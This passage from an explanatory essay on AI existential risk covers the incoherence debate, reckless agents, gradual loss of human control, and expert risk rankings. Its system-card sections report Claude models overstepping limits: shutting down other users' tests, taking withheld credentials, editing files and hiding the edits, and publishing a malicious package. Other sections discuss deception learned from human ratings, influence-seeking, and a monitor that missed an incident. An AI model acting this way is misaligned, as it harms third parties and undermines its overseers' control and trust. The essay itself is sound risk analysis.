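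Harder questions take longer to answer, so difficulty might explain the finding. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate but substantially more incoherent. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions but leaves another explanation open. A long argument can make any of the possible answers look plausible, while a short one may do so for only one or two. Long attempts would then reach a wider range of answers because of the questions, whatever the model.

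Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. But on the hardest questions, their errors were about as incoherent or more so, and that trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias much faster than variance. The researchers think this is because models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. If the same were true of advanced AI, a system that failed would typically have roughly the right goal but sometimes fail to pursue it. In a blog post about the results, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant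 melts down.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. Suppose a model's total error is 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance and 0.02 is bias. Averaging eight independent attempts cuts the variance to 0.01, for a total error of 0.03. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini. They caution that averaging is often impractical for agents acting in the world, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again. People could still have several copies of an agent vote before it takes a consequential action, though this would require extra time and computing.

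### Does incoherence make a model safer?

The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* accepts that incoherence may increase with task length but rejects most of the paper's conclusions about advanced AI. The critic objects that "incoherent" makes people think of a confused agent, while the study measures only the share of error that comes from variance. One example is a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, but that hardly shows that it won't pursue harmful goals.

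To illustrate this objection with a yes-or-no behavior, suppose a model tries to take over a computer network in a fraction *p* of its runs and behaves perfectly in the rest. Its average behavior differs from the ideal by *p*, so its squared bias is *p*². Its total error is *p* and its variance is *p* − *p*², so its incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is 1 − *p*. A model that attempts a takeover in every run therefore has an incoherence of 0%, while one that attempts it in one run out of a thousand has an incoherence of 99.9%, even if each attempt is patient, skilled and entirely devoted to gaining power.

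Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that high variance would still be much better, because any wrong goals would not be consistent across copies of the model or over time. In the example, they are not consistent across copies, so a thousand copies would make about one attempt between them instead of a thousand coordinated ones. But the study measures how much the results of separate attempts differ, and a model could pursue one goal steadily within each attempt. The study therefore doesn't establish that a single run will drop a wrong goal before it does damage.

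In a comment on the critique, another author accepted part of it and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. The researchers have since renamed it "error-incoherence", and Sohl-Dickstein apologized for parts of the blog post, which he called sloppy.

The critic had argued that in most of the experiments, larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, saying that two of the three main comparisons clearly link greater intelligence to *less* coherent errors. But those two are the survey of human opinion and the experiment with small models trained to imitate an optimizer. The third, which tested language models on ordinary questions, had mixed results. The evidence therefore supports the claim that making models larger doesn't reliably make their errors consistent, but it gives little indication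 of whether very capable models will be hot messes.

Sohl-Dickstein and the critic also disagree about how far such measurements extend to superintelligent systems. The critic thinks we can learn almost nothing about such systems from small models that imitate an optimizer, because those models fail from lack of ability rather than from pursuing a different goal. Sohl-Dickstein replies that trends measured in toy systems have often continued up to capable models, and he trusts such trends more than thought experiments. He adds that AI companies are working hard to reduce the total number of errors but aren't trying to change how those errors divide into bias and variance.

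Hägele and colleagues make an exception for badly chosen training goals. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more consistently, and they worry that this bias would come to dominate as other errors disappear. They believe their own tasks had no serious flaws of this sort, but real training does. OpenAI, for example, rewarded an agent for copying a hidden program that it was supposed to imitate. So even by the researchers' account, incoherence offers little protection against systems that learn the wrong lesson from a faulty reward.

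More recent agents also seem able to stay on one task for a long time. The Claude models that broke into real organizations' systems were careless about whom they harmed, but each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found that the models kept working on the exercise throughout, except when they tried to end it.

### Competent but careless

A reckless agent can be highly competent and entirely consistent, so a theory of incoherent errors doesn't explain its behavior. Much of the public evidence about recklessness comes from system cards, the reports that AI developers publish about new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners, uses the word "reckless" for cases where a model appears to ignore explicit or common-sense safety limits.

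Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model up to that time and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a beginner but leads clients up much more dangerous climbs. Suppose an older model acts recklessly in 3% of difficult tasks and does $1,000 of damage each time. A newer model does so in only 0.3% of those tasks, but its greater skill and access raise the damage to $100,000 each time. The average damage per task rises from $30 to $300, even though the newer model acts recklessly a tenth as often.

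Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using the model, nearly all of them involving early versions. In several, the model was simply careless with access it already had:

- A researcher asked the model to stop one test that was no longer useful. It shut down every similar test on the server, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful.
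- While preparing code for an employee, the model posted it on a public web page against the employee's wishes.

In other cases, the model gained access that nobody had given it. Early versions searched the memory of running programs for login credentials and obtained some that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. One version found a way to edit files without permission, then made sure its edits wouldn't appear in the record of changes.

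Recklessness and power-seeking are hard to separate in these cases. Taking credentials gives the model new power, but shutting down everyone's tests does not. Supporters of the rival view can therefore cite only some of these incidents as evidence of a separate danger.

Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the models were trying to complete their assigned tasks by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. But when early versions covered up what they had done, their internal activity included signals that researchers associate with concealment and strategic manipulation. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the models knew they were being deceptive. Such attempts at concealment occurred in less than 0.001% of interactions, and Anthropic found no clear cases in the final version.

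The final version also did well in a test of destructive behavior, which simulated workplaces where it had to finish a difficult job under time pressure with nobody to ask for guidance. It took destructive actions 0.3% of the time, less often than any earlier model that Anthropic tested. Another 0.5% of the time, it gave up without looking properly for a safe solution. But Anthropic had not foreseen how severe the earlier incidents would be, because its usual tests had trouble reproducing long sessions on networked computers.

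Anthropic has reported similar behavior in other models. In its risk update for Mythos Preview, the company says Claude Opus 4.6 also sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. The later Mythos 5 still took some reckless or destructive actions for its users, and Anthropic says the model's internal activity indicates that it was aware these actions crossed a line.

A model's reasoning can also lead it to conclude wrongly that no limit applies. In July 2026, Anthropic described the break-ins by its models as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, which also uncovered a fourth incident, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness combined with *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever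 way lets it continue.

Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. It published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic reran the model from points midway through the incident, with clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its behavior hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack.

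In a simulated version of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The yes-or-no formula gives an incoherence of about 20% for Mythos 5 and 70% for the newer models, so Mythos 5 was fairly consistently reckless. The newer models are safer because they take the harmful action less often, and their higher incoherence is only a side effect of that.

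### Can direct harm reach existential scale?

None of these incidents came close to a global disaster. As long as an agent doesn't seek more power, the access people gave it limits how fast it can do damage, and people can usually stop it. Those limits could fail, for example, when people delegate a very large amount of power, a single act is irreversible, the harm spreads by itself, or many copies share the same fault.

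The answer depends partly on how bad the harm could get. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% or more of the world's population over a wide area but humanity can still recover. Humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe.

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm. An AI system with Petrov's duties and the authority to launch a counterattack could start a nuclear war by getting that judgment wrong, without acquiring any power beyond what people had already given it.

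A nuclear war could kill an enormous number of people, but Grey and Segerie class it as a catastrophic risk, one from which humanity could eventually recover. They cite an argument that a permanent collapse of civilization is possible but extremely unlikely. If that is right, an AI error that started a nuclear war would usually be catastrophic rather than existential. People can also prevent such an error by refusing to give AI systems authority over nuclear weapons.

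An irreversible act can do lasting damage even if people notice it at once. When Mythos Preview posted an employee's code on a public page, the employee could delete the page but not any copies strangers had already made. For ordinary code, the loss is minor. A research agent that was equally careless with the design of a dangerous pathogen could put millions of lives at risk in a few seconds. Any harm would come from people using the design, so its scale would depend on who they were and how well others could defend against it. Anthropic urged its partners not to use Mythos Preview where reckless actions could lead to "hard-to-reverse harms".

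Harm that spreads by itself is a more serious challenge to the argument that direct harm is limited. Pathogens and computer viruses, which Carlsmith concedes are the closer comparison for power-seeking AI, can escape from an agent that seeks no power. In 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It kept reinfecting the same computers until they slowed to a halt, though it wasn't designed to destroy anything. A common estimate is that it reached about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. Programmers stopped it within days.

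A pathogen can do far more damage than a computer program like this one. The 1918 flu pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people, according to Grey and Segerie, but humanity recovered. A pathogen can evolve resistance to a vaccine, but it can't plan to stop people from making one, so stopping it doesn't require outwitting it. If each infected person would infect 2.5 others, for example, preventing more than 60% of those infections is enough to make the outbreak shrink.

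This protection could fail against an engineered virus that spread quickly and killed nearly everyone, to which Carlsmith compares a powerful misaligned AI. A reckless research agent that created such a virus and let it escape could cause an existential catastrophe without seeking power. An incompetent agent would be much less likely to do this because designing the virus would take great skill, so the most plausible source is an agent that is excellent at biology but careless about safety.

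A small fault in a model can become a large one when many copies fail together. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose name was similar to that of the fictional target in their exercise. Different models may also fail together. Hägele and colleagues cite research suggesting that errors become more alike across models as they grow larger and more capable.

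Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each run a city's water supply, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten cities lose their water each day, and the other cities can send help. The chance that more than 30 lose it on the same day is less than one in a million. If all the copies share a fault with the same trigger, the average number of failures is the same, but nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day all 1,000 cities lose their water at once and none can help the others.

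Incoherence protects people here because random errors tend not to happen at the same time. Copies of an AI system could still fail together because of a shared fault, even if none of them had a wrong goal. Such a failure could kill many people if it hit food, water and electricity together, but it is hard to see how it would become an existential catastrophe by itself. Nothing would stop the survivors from switching the systems off, and a developer that understood the fault could correct every copy with the same update.

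The risk is greater when several of these conditions hold together. A fault shared by the AI systems controlling several countries' nuclear weapons would combine very large delegated power, an irreversible act and many copies. The escaped virus combines an irreversible act with harm that spreads. But in both cases people must first create most of the danger, by handing over the weapons or letting an agent work on lethal pathogens, and they could refuse to do either. Refusing would offer less protection against a power-seeking system, because it might obtain weapons or laboratories that people had tried to keep from it.

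### Google DeepMind's case for treating mistakes separately

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers who work on severe harm should focus less on mistakes. Their paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), distinguishes mistakes from misalignment. A mistake is harm that an AI system causes without realizing it, for example by overloading a power line that it doesn't know needs repair. A misaligned system knowingly does something its developer didn't intend.

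Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes because the two require different defenses. A misaligned AI system may itself be an opponent, while mistakes are hard to prevent only because the world is complicated. Engineers have long experience with that problem, and ordinary safety practices such as testing have already made severe harm from human mistakes unlikely. Shah and colleagues expect these practices to work about as well for AI mistakes, so they consider severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely than severe harm from misalignment or deliberate misuse.

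This is a good argument about incompetent agents. A fault that occurs at random will usually show up in a few hundred tests, and several copies can check one another's work if their errors are independent. The comparison with human mistakes is less reassuring when copies share a fault, because two human inspectors rarely have exactly the same blind spot. Safety practices also protect people only if companies follow them, and Knight Capital didn't.

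The argument applies much less well to reckless agents. If Anthropic is right that Mythos 5 knew its actions crossed a line, those actions count as misalignment rather than mistakes in Google DeepMind's sense, even though the model was only trying to finish its task. Recklessness therefore belongs among the problems that Shah and colleagues consider most serious, and it needs defenses that still work when the agent's account of events is wrong.

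Some defenses meet this standard better than others. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. A new monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it judged from that reasoning that the targets were simulated. Other new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behavior.

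## Could humans lose control without any AI seeking power?

When an AI agent causes an accident, someone usually wants to stop it and can. Some researchers think people could, through their own choices, gradually lose this ability to correct mistakes, with no AI working against them.

In a hypothetical case, a bank lets an AI system decide who gets a loan, and at first staff check every decision. Rival banks that skip the checks are faster and cheaper, so this bank drops its checks too. Its managers judge the system by quarterly profits, which keep rising even after the system starts steering customers into debts they can't repay. Ten years later, nobody at the bank remembers how to assess a loan by hand. The managers could still make a change but would lose their jobs if profits fell, and the customers who want one have no way to make it happen. The system is therefore likely to stay in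 place, even though it has never tried to protect itself.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control just because AI disrupts things they depend on, even if no AI takes control from them. That loss may be small or temporary, so anyone arguing that it poses an existential risk also has to explain why people could not recover.

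### Getting what we measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways humans could lose control. The first arises because trial and error works best when success is easy to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, so that AI becomes very good at persuading people and lowering reported crime, but not at informing people or preventing crime.

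Suppose a police department has 100 hours to spend. Preventing a crime takes ten hours, and discouraging a victim from reporting one takes two. The department could spend all its time preventing crime and reduce the number of reported crimes by 10, or spend it all discouraging victims and reduce the number by 50 without making anyone safer. An AI system that the department rewards for lower reported crime would do best by discouraging victims, even if it did not seek power.

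Christiano thinks people will notice such problems at first and fix them with better measures and new rules. But as AI systems do more of the work, checking them may become too complex for people, who will then hand it to other AI systems that also pursue something measurable. Since many people will be getting richer, people may never all agree that something has gone wrong. Human reasoning would slowly lose its influence over the future, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper".

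The story doesn't fully explain why people couldn't recover. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, suggests five reasons:

- **Competition.** A police chief who stops using a biased crime-prediction program may see reported crime rise, which would hurt her career.
- **Lobbying.** People who profit from the systems will oppose limits on them. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019.
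- **Ambiguity.** It may be unclear whether things are getting worse, because the numbers that people track will be improving.
- **Dependence.** Society may no longer be able to function without the systems.
- **Opposition.** The AI systems may themselves resist being changed.

Clarke thinks the first three could delay a solution, but that only dependence or opposition could make the problem permanent. A system that opposes correction is already close to seeking power, so dependence is the only clear route to permanent loss of control without power-seeking. Clarke's historical examples divide in a similar way. Farming arguably made many people's lives worse, but it persisted because it was productive and people had lost the skills to live by hunting and gathering. The Māori of New Zealand lost control over their future partly because rival chiefs each needed guns and because trade with the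 British brought real benefits. But the British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war, so that case also involved an opponent.

### When selection favors influence

In Christiano's second scenario, developers create influence-seeking systems without meaning to. Training tries out a huge number of ways a system could behave and keeps those that perform well. A system that wanted influence would also perform well, since that would get developers to use it more widely. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many goals could lead to influence-seeking, but training may give a system roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively.

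Influence-seeking systems would behave helpfully as long as that served them. Christiano worries about a time when society depends on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed together. A war or natural disaster might then set off a chain of failures in which these systems no longer have a reason to cooperate.

Selection can also concentrate power in systems that never intend to gain it. Suppose AI-run companies that happen to reinvest all their profits have 1% of an industry's business and grow by 20% a year relative to the rest. They would have 49% of the business after 25 years and 99% after 50, even if each only followed a simple accounting rule. The digital organisms in Ofria's experiment likewise evolved to evade his test without understanding it.

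Those companies don't meet the definition of misaligned power-seeking, which requires an active effort by an AI system. If a regulator limited reinvestment, the accounting rule couldn't have foreseen the limit or planned around it. But competition might then favor companies that happened to have a way around the limit, and eventually systems that can plan. Christiano's influence-seekers understand the world well enough to plan this way. Selection can therefore produce both power that no system intended to gain and systems that intend to gain it.

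Trying to remove such systems could make matters worse. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that developers who carelessly train away the easily spotted ones, such as those that pursue reward, risk ending up with influence-seekers that are harder to remove.

### What keeps institutions responsive to people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if AI improves slowly and AI systems never coordinate to seek power. In the paper's view, institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people's work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on people in this way.

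Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American economic output, and about 60% of output pays for labor. Companies sell coffee because people want it and can afford it, and most people can afford it because they can do useful work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, but AI may become better and cheaper at nearly all tasks. People would then lose wages, the power to strike and much of their influence as customers.

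The early signs could be misleading. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first but collapse before automation is complete. People might stay rich afterward through investments or government payments, while making fewer and fewer of the important decisions. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from lost jobs to unmet basic needs, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and from meeting those needs.

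Ideas and customs have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. This has limited how harmful beliefs can become. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, a belief could spread widely without benefiting the people who hold it. Kulveit and colleagues mention a mild early example, Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and even another company's model can easily slip into similar behavior.

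Governments need people to pay taxes and run offices. They also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. If a government spends $10,000 a year on a citizen's education and health, and the citizen's work brings in $15,000 a year in tax, even a ruler who cared only about money would want to keep spending. If AI did that work and the citizen paid only $1,000 in tax, the government would lose $9,000 a year on the same spending. An automated army would also be less likely to refuse an order to fire on protesters.

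States that live on oil revenue give some support to this part of the argument, because they depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. That suggests institutions built while people still have bargaining power may survive after it weakens, though even oil states need people to run their governments and armies.

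Kulveit and colleagues expect problems in one area to spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. Attempts to fix a problem in one area can also move it to another. A government could tax AI profits and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

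"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. It treats limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, because the more people give up by obeying a limit, the stronger their incentive to evade it. It also says that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping humans from gradually losing influence.

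### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* existential risks, in which an abrupt event such as an AI takeover causes the catastrophe, from *accumulative* ones. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes her example of a "perfect storm" that combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

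Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, but the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* may not. There, the economy could keep growing while people's share of control shrinks toward zero, so a society that watched only for signs of breakdown might miss what was happening.

Decisive and accumulative risks differ in how a catastrophe unfolds, not in whether AI systems seek power. Carlsmith's argument allows for many systems that gain power over years, and a single mistaken missile launch could cause an abrupt catastrophe without any system seeking power.

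### Deception without a plan for power

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks Christiano's first scenario is more likely by default than one in which an AI system deceives people as part of a plan to gain power. Developers often train models by having people rate their answers. If a model writes a report with a hidden error and the raters like it, training rewards the model for misleading them. Because training on human approval rewards deception directly, Wentworth questions the assumption that deception requires long-term planning and a desire for power.

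A model trained this way might have no deceptive thoughts for researchers to find. Wentworth compares it to people who make themselves look good without planning to deceive anyone, often because they have deceived themselves first.

One reply is that deception alone shouldn't lead to a global catastrophe. A chatbot that deceived everyone it spoke to would do a lot of harm, but its deceptions wouldn't add up to a takeover unless it had some larger aim. Wentworth answers that companies will let AI systems run much of the economy because it is profitable. If training has taught these systems to make things look good, people may not realize how badly things are going. The systems whose deception happens to win them more influence will also tend to earn more, so economic competition can partly replace the plan for power in Carlsmith's argument.

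Wentworth also argues that a story with fewer assumptions should be more probable. That is true if the shorter story leaves open whether the systems seek power, but not if it says that they don't, because that is also an assumption. A Google DeepMind researcher who replied to Wentworth guessed that existential catastrophes from misalignment were about 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not to involve it. This is only one person's guess, but it is compatible with Wentworth's point that training on human approval rewards deception.

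### Would people see it coming?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, questions whether everyone would lose power. If AI makes labor worthless, income should go to whoever owns the machines and companies, and by default those owners will be people. They could also have AI systems invest for them. Extreme power held by a small group of people is therefore more likely, according to the response. Its guess is that disempowerment of all humans, with AI alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

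In the discussion below the response, Kulveit replied that ownership protects people only as long as governments enforce it, and that owning something in name doesn't guarantee control of it. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, for example, but he no longer decides how to spend them. Another participant objected that kings didn't lose their power gradually and unnoticed. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and later monarchs gave up powers under the threat of revolution. On that reading, the example suggests that rulers usually notice and resist when someone is taking their power.

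People might also get better warnings than any king did, because truthful AI advisers could tell political leaders and company directors that their policies would eventually leave them powerless. Only a few countries and companies would need to agree on a solution. Kulveit doubts that leaders have that much freedom. He thinks the head of a large organization often serves the organization's interests more than it serves theirs, and that the most capable AI systems may be loyal to organizations rather than individuals. An AI adviser inside a government might refuse to help with reforms that threatened that government.

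Kulveit accepts that personal AI assistants representing citizens would help, but he expects a citizen's cheap assistant to lose to a corporation's expensive one. Corporate systems could also coordinate more easily because they would share a goal, while citizens want different things. He concludes that people would also need a state committed to protecting their power. This is a reasonable objection to relying on personal assistants alone, but it doesn't explain why the owners and leaders with the best systems would lose control too.

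Whether humans could lose control without any AI seeking power depends mostly on competition. Suppose two countries decide each year whether to keep humans in charge of their AI systems. If both do, each gains 3 points. If only one does, it gains nothing and its rival gains 4. If neither does, each gains 1. Each year there is a 90% chance of another, so the contest lasts ten years on average.

If each country can punish a breach by removing its own human controls, keeping the agreement is the better choice. Keeping it yields 3 × 10 = 30 points on average, while breaking it yields 4 in the first year and 1 in each of the nine expected years after that, or 13 in total. But if breaking the agreement permanently defeats the other country, that country can't punish the breach, and breaking it yields 4 × 10 = 40 points on average.

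*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts repeated competition in which groups benefit from cooperating. Defenders of the original gradual disempowerment paper picture something closer to a single decisive contest, in which groups that insist on human control fall behind before they can respond. This could happen only if the small delay caused by waiting for human approval decided the outcome, and nobody has shown that it would. In a slower contest, a country that fell behind would have time to retaliate or seek allies.

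A slow process also gives people time to understand the problem, and they could use AI to work on it. According to the response, even moderately well-aligned systems might quickly learn how to align their successors better. Slight misalignment might therefore not last long enough for people to lose control gradually.

Jedlička argues that scenarios of gradual loss of control include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out resistance, political conflict and other reactions that could slow or reverse it. He compares expectations to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. People who fear losing control to AI could likewise organize against that loss long before it happened. Jedlička doesn't claim that this would be safe, and he thinks the conflict itself could be among the most serious disruptions.

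Christiano's scenario includes resistance, but he expects popular movements for reform to be poorly directed, and countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. A slow decline gives people an advantage only if they still have the power to act once they agree on what to do. If wages grew at first and then collapsed, many people might not see a reason to act until they had already lost much of their bargaining power.

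The response's author became more sympathetic to the scenario after trying to construct the best version of it. In it, people prefer AI advisers that flatter them, companies stop offering truthful ones, and new ideologies justify giving AI systems more control. The systems don't seek power, but they use over 99% of the resources they control for things people don't value. Even so, the author thinks cultural changes this large are unlikely.

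### The three claims compared

The case for singling out power-seeking rests on opposition to correction, self-reinforcement and generality. Each has a counterpart in a gradual loss of control.

| | Misaligned power-seeking | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to correction | AI systems resist because losing power would hinder their goals | People and organizations resist because change would cost them money or influence |
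| Self-reinforcement | A system uses its power to gain more | Firms and states that rely on AI outcompete others and change the rules in their favor |
| Generality | Power is useful for many goals | Competition rewards replacing people, whatever goals the AI systems have |

The clearest difference is the kind of opposition people would face. A company that lobbies against a law is open to public criticism, and its directors want to keep living in a world that people control. An AI system might copy itself in secret and have no interest in keeping people in control. But people can at least try to switch off a rogue system, while a whole economy has no off switch, and stopping it would hurt the people who depend on it.

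The difference also narrows toward the end of some gradual scenarios. In Christiano's first scenario, millions of AI systems pursuing simple goals eventually work against large-scale attempts to fix the problem. A commenter on his essay adds that AI systems would by then control most military force, so people couldn't take back power even if they were united. If the systems actively defend that control, the scenario now involves misaligned power-seeking, so it no longer shows that people can permanently lose control without it.

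Self-reinforcement works in much the same way whether AI systems steal resources or people hand them over. In the growth model, the human share of resources shrinks whenever AI-held resources grow faster than human-held ones, regardless of how the AI systems got them. A gradual handover has one additional check, because owners can demand a larger share of the profits as long as their ownership is still honored.

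A gradual loss of control doesn't require AI systems to have long-term goals, understand what power would do for them, or have an opportunity for a takeover that is worth the risk. But it requires more of society than a takeover does. AI has to become cheaper than people at nearly everything, governments have to fail to coordinate, and even the people with the most to lose have to fail to prevent it.

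## How do experts and developers rank these risks?

Power-seeking, recklessness, incompetence and a gradual loss of control call for different precautions, so it would help to know which experts fear most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the rest of the group answered and why, and can then change their answers. The last of three rounds was in November 2025, so the ratings don't reflect the break-ins of 2026.

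### What the experts rated

The experts came from 37 countries. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The largest group worked at universities, and nine said they worked at a frontier AI company.

Two of the 24 categories come closest to the contrast between power-seeking and incompetent agents. "AI misalignment" covers systems that act against human goals or values, and its definition mentions deception, power-seeking and self-copying as possible results. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers systems that fail to perform reliably. Experts rated a risk's severity only if they claimed relevant expertise, which 125 did for misalignment and 127 did for capability and robustness.

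The match is loose, however. The misalignment category includes direct harm from a wrong goal, such as the grid system that favors town A. Some power-seeking would fall under "dangerous capabilities", which covers abilities such as hacking and self-copying whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or malfunction. No category is devoted to recklessness. The study therefore measures how worried experts are about misaligned AI, but not how much of that worry is about power-seeking.

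### Likelihood and severity

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and human rights. Experts did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as before, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

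Two risks with the same average severity can have very different chances of causing a catastrophe. Suppose an expert is certain that one risk will do substantial harm (level 3) and thinks another is equally likely to do negligible or catastrophic harm. Both average 3, but the chance of catastrophe is 0% for the first and 50% for the second.

| Risk | Average severity, no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, with precautions |
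|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 3.44 or lower | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The experts ranked false information, but not misalignment, among the top five risks by average severity. Yet they thought misalignment was more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe. The expected harm from misalignment is concentrated in the worst outcomes, which matter most to an argument about existential risk.

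Lack of capability or robustness is also outside the top five. With precautions, all 24 risks stayed at 5% or above and only five stayed above 10%, so its chance of causing a catastrophe is between 5% and 10%, the same range as misalignment. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to their severity scale could move individual risks across the 10% line, so a gap of a few points between these two risks would mean little.

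The experts' written reasons show how they pictured each failure. One expected that by 2030 leading models would reliably complete work that takes a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which could let misaligned agents carry out sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another expected many narrow agents to do smaller amounts of economic and social damage. On robustness, one expert thought a catastrophe was possible if fragile AI components ran critical infrastructure or defense systems without a backup, but that testing, fail-safe design and human oversight would make most of the harm much less severe.

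Every expert also chose up to three of the 24 risks as their top concerns, whatever their specialty. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%. Misalignment was again outside the top five.

None of these catastrophes has to be existential. A million deaths would be about one in 8,000 people worldwide, and $100 billion is a tenth of the damage that Carlsmith suggests as a yardstick for high-impact power-seeking. A risk could rank high in the study because it might cause several disasters of this size, even if humanity would recover from all of them.

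### Why agreement would be weak evidence

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Some participants nominated themselves, and colleagues recommended others. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey.

Uneven response rates could skew a survey's average. Suppose half the experts in a field put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and the other half put it at 2%, for an average of 11%. If the worried half are four times as likely to answer the survey, the average among respondents is about 16%.

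Specialization could add to the effect. The experts who rated misalignment and reliability had each chosen to study the risk they rated, so a difference between the two risks' ratings may partly reflect a difference between the two groups of raters. The Delphi method can correct misunderstandings, but experts' answers are no longer independent once they have read one another's.

The experts didn't agree closely about severity. They disagreed most about how likely catastrophes were, and misalignment was among the most divisive risks. There is no historical record of such catastrophes to estimate a rate from.

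Forecasts from other groups are much lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives an expert estimate of 0.3% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that one earlier forecasting tournament, which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, produced estimates for 2030 of 0.01% to 0.35%. They consider their own figures broadly consistent with estimates on forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. Still, past research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

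In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, study co-author Peter Slattery says the results are a list of what experts think deserves attention now, not predictions that these things will happen.

### Two earlier comparisons

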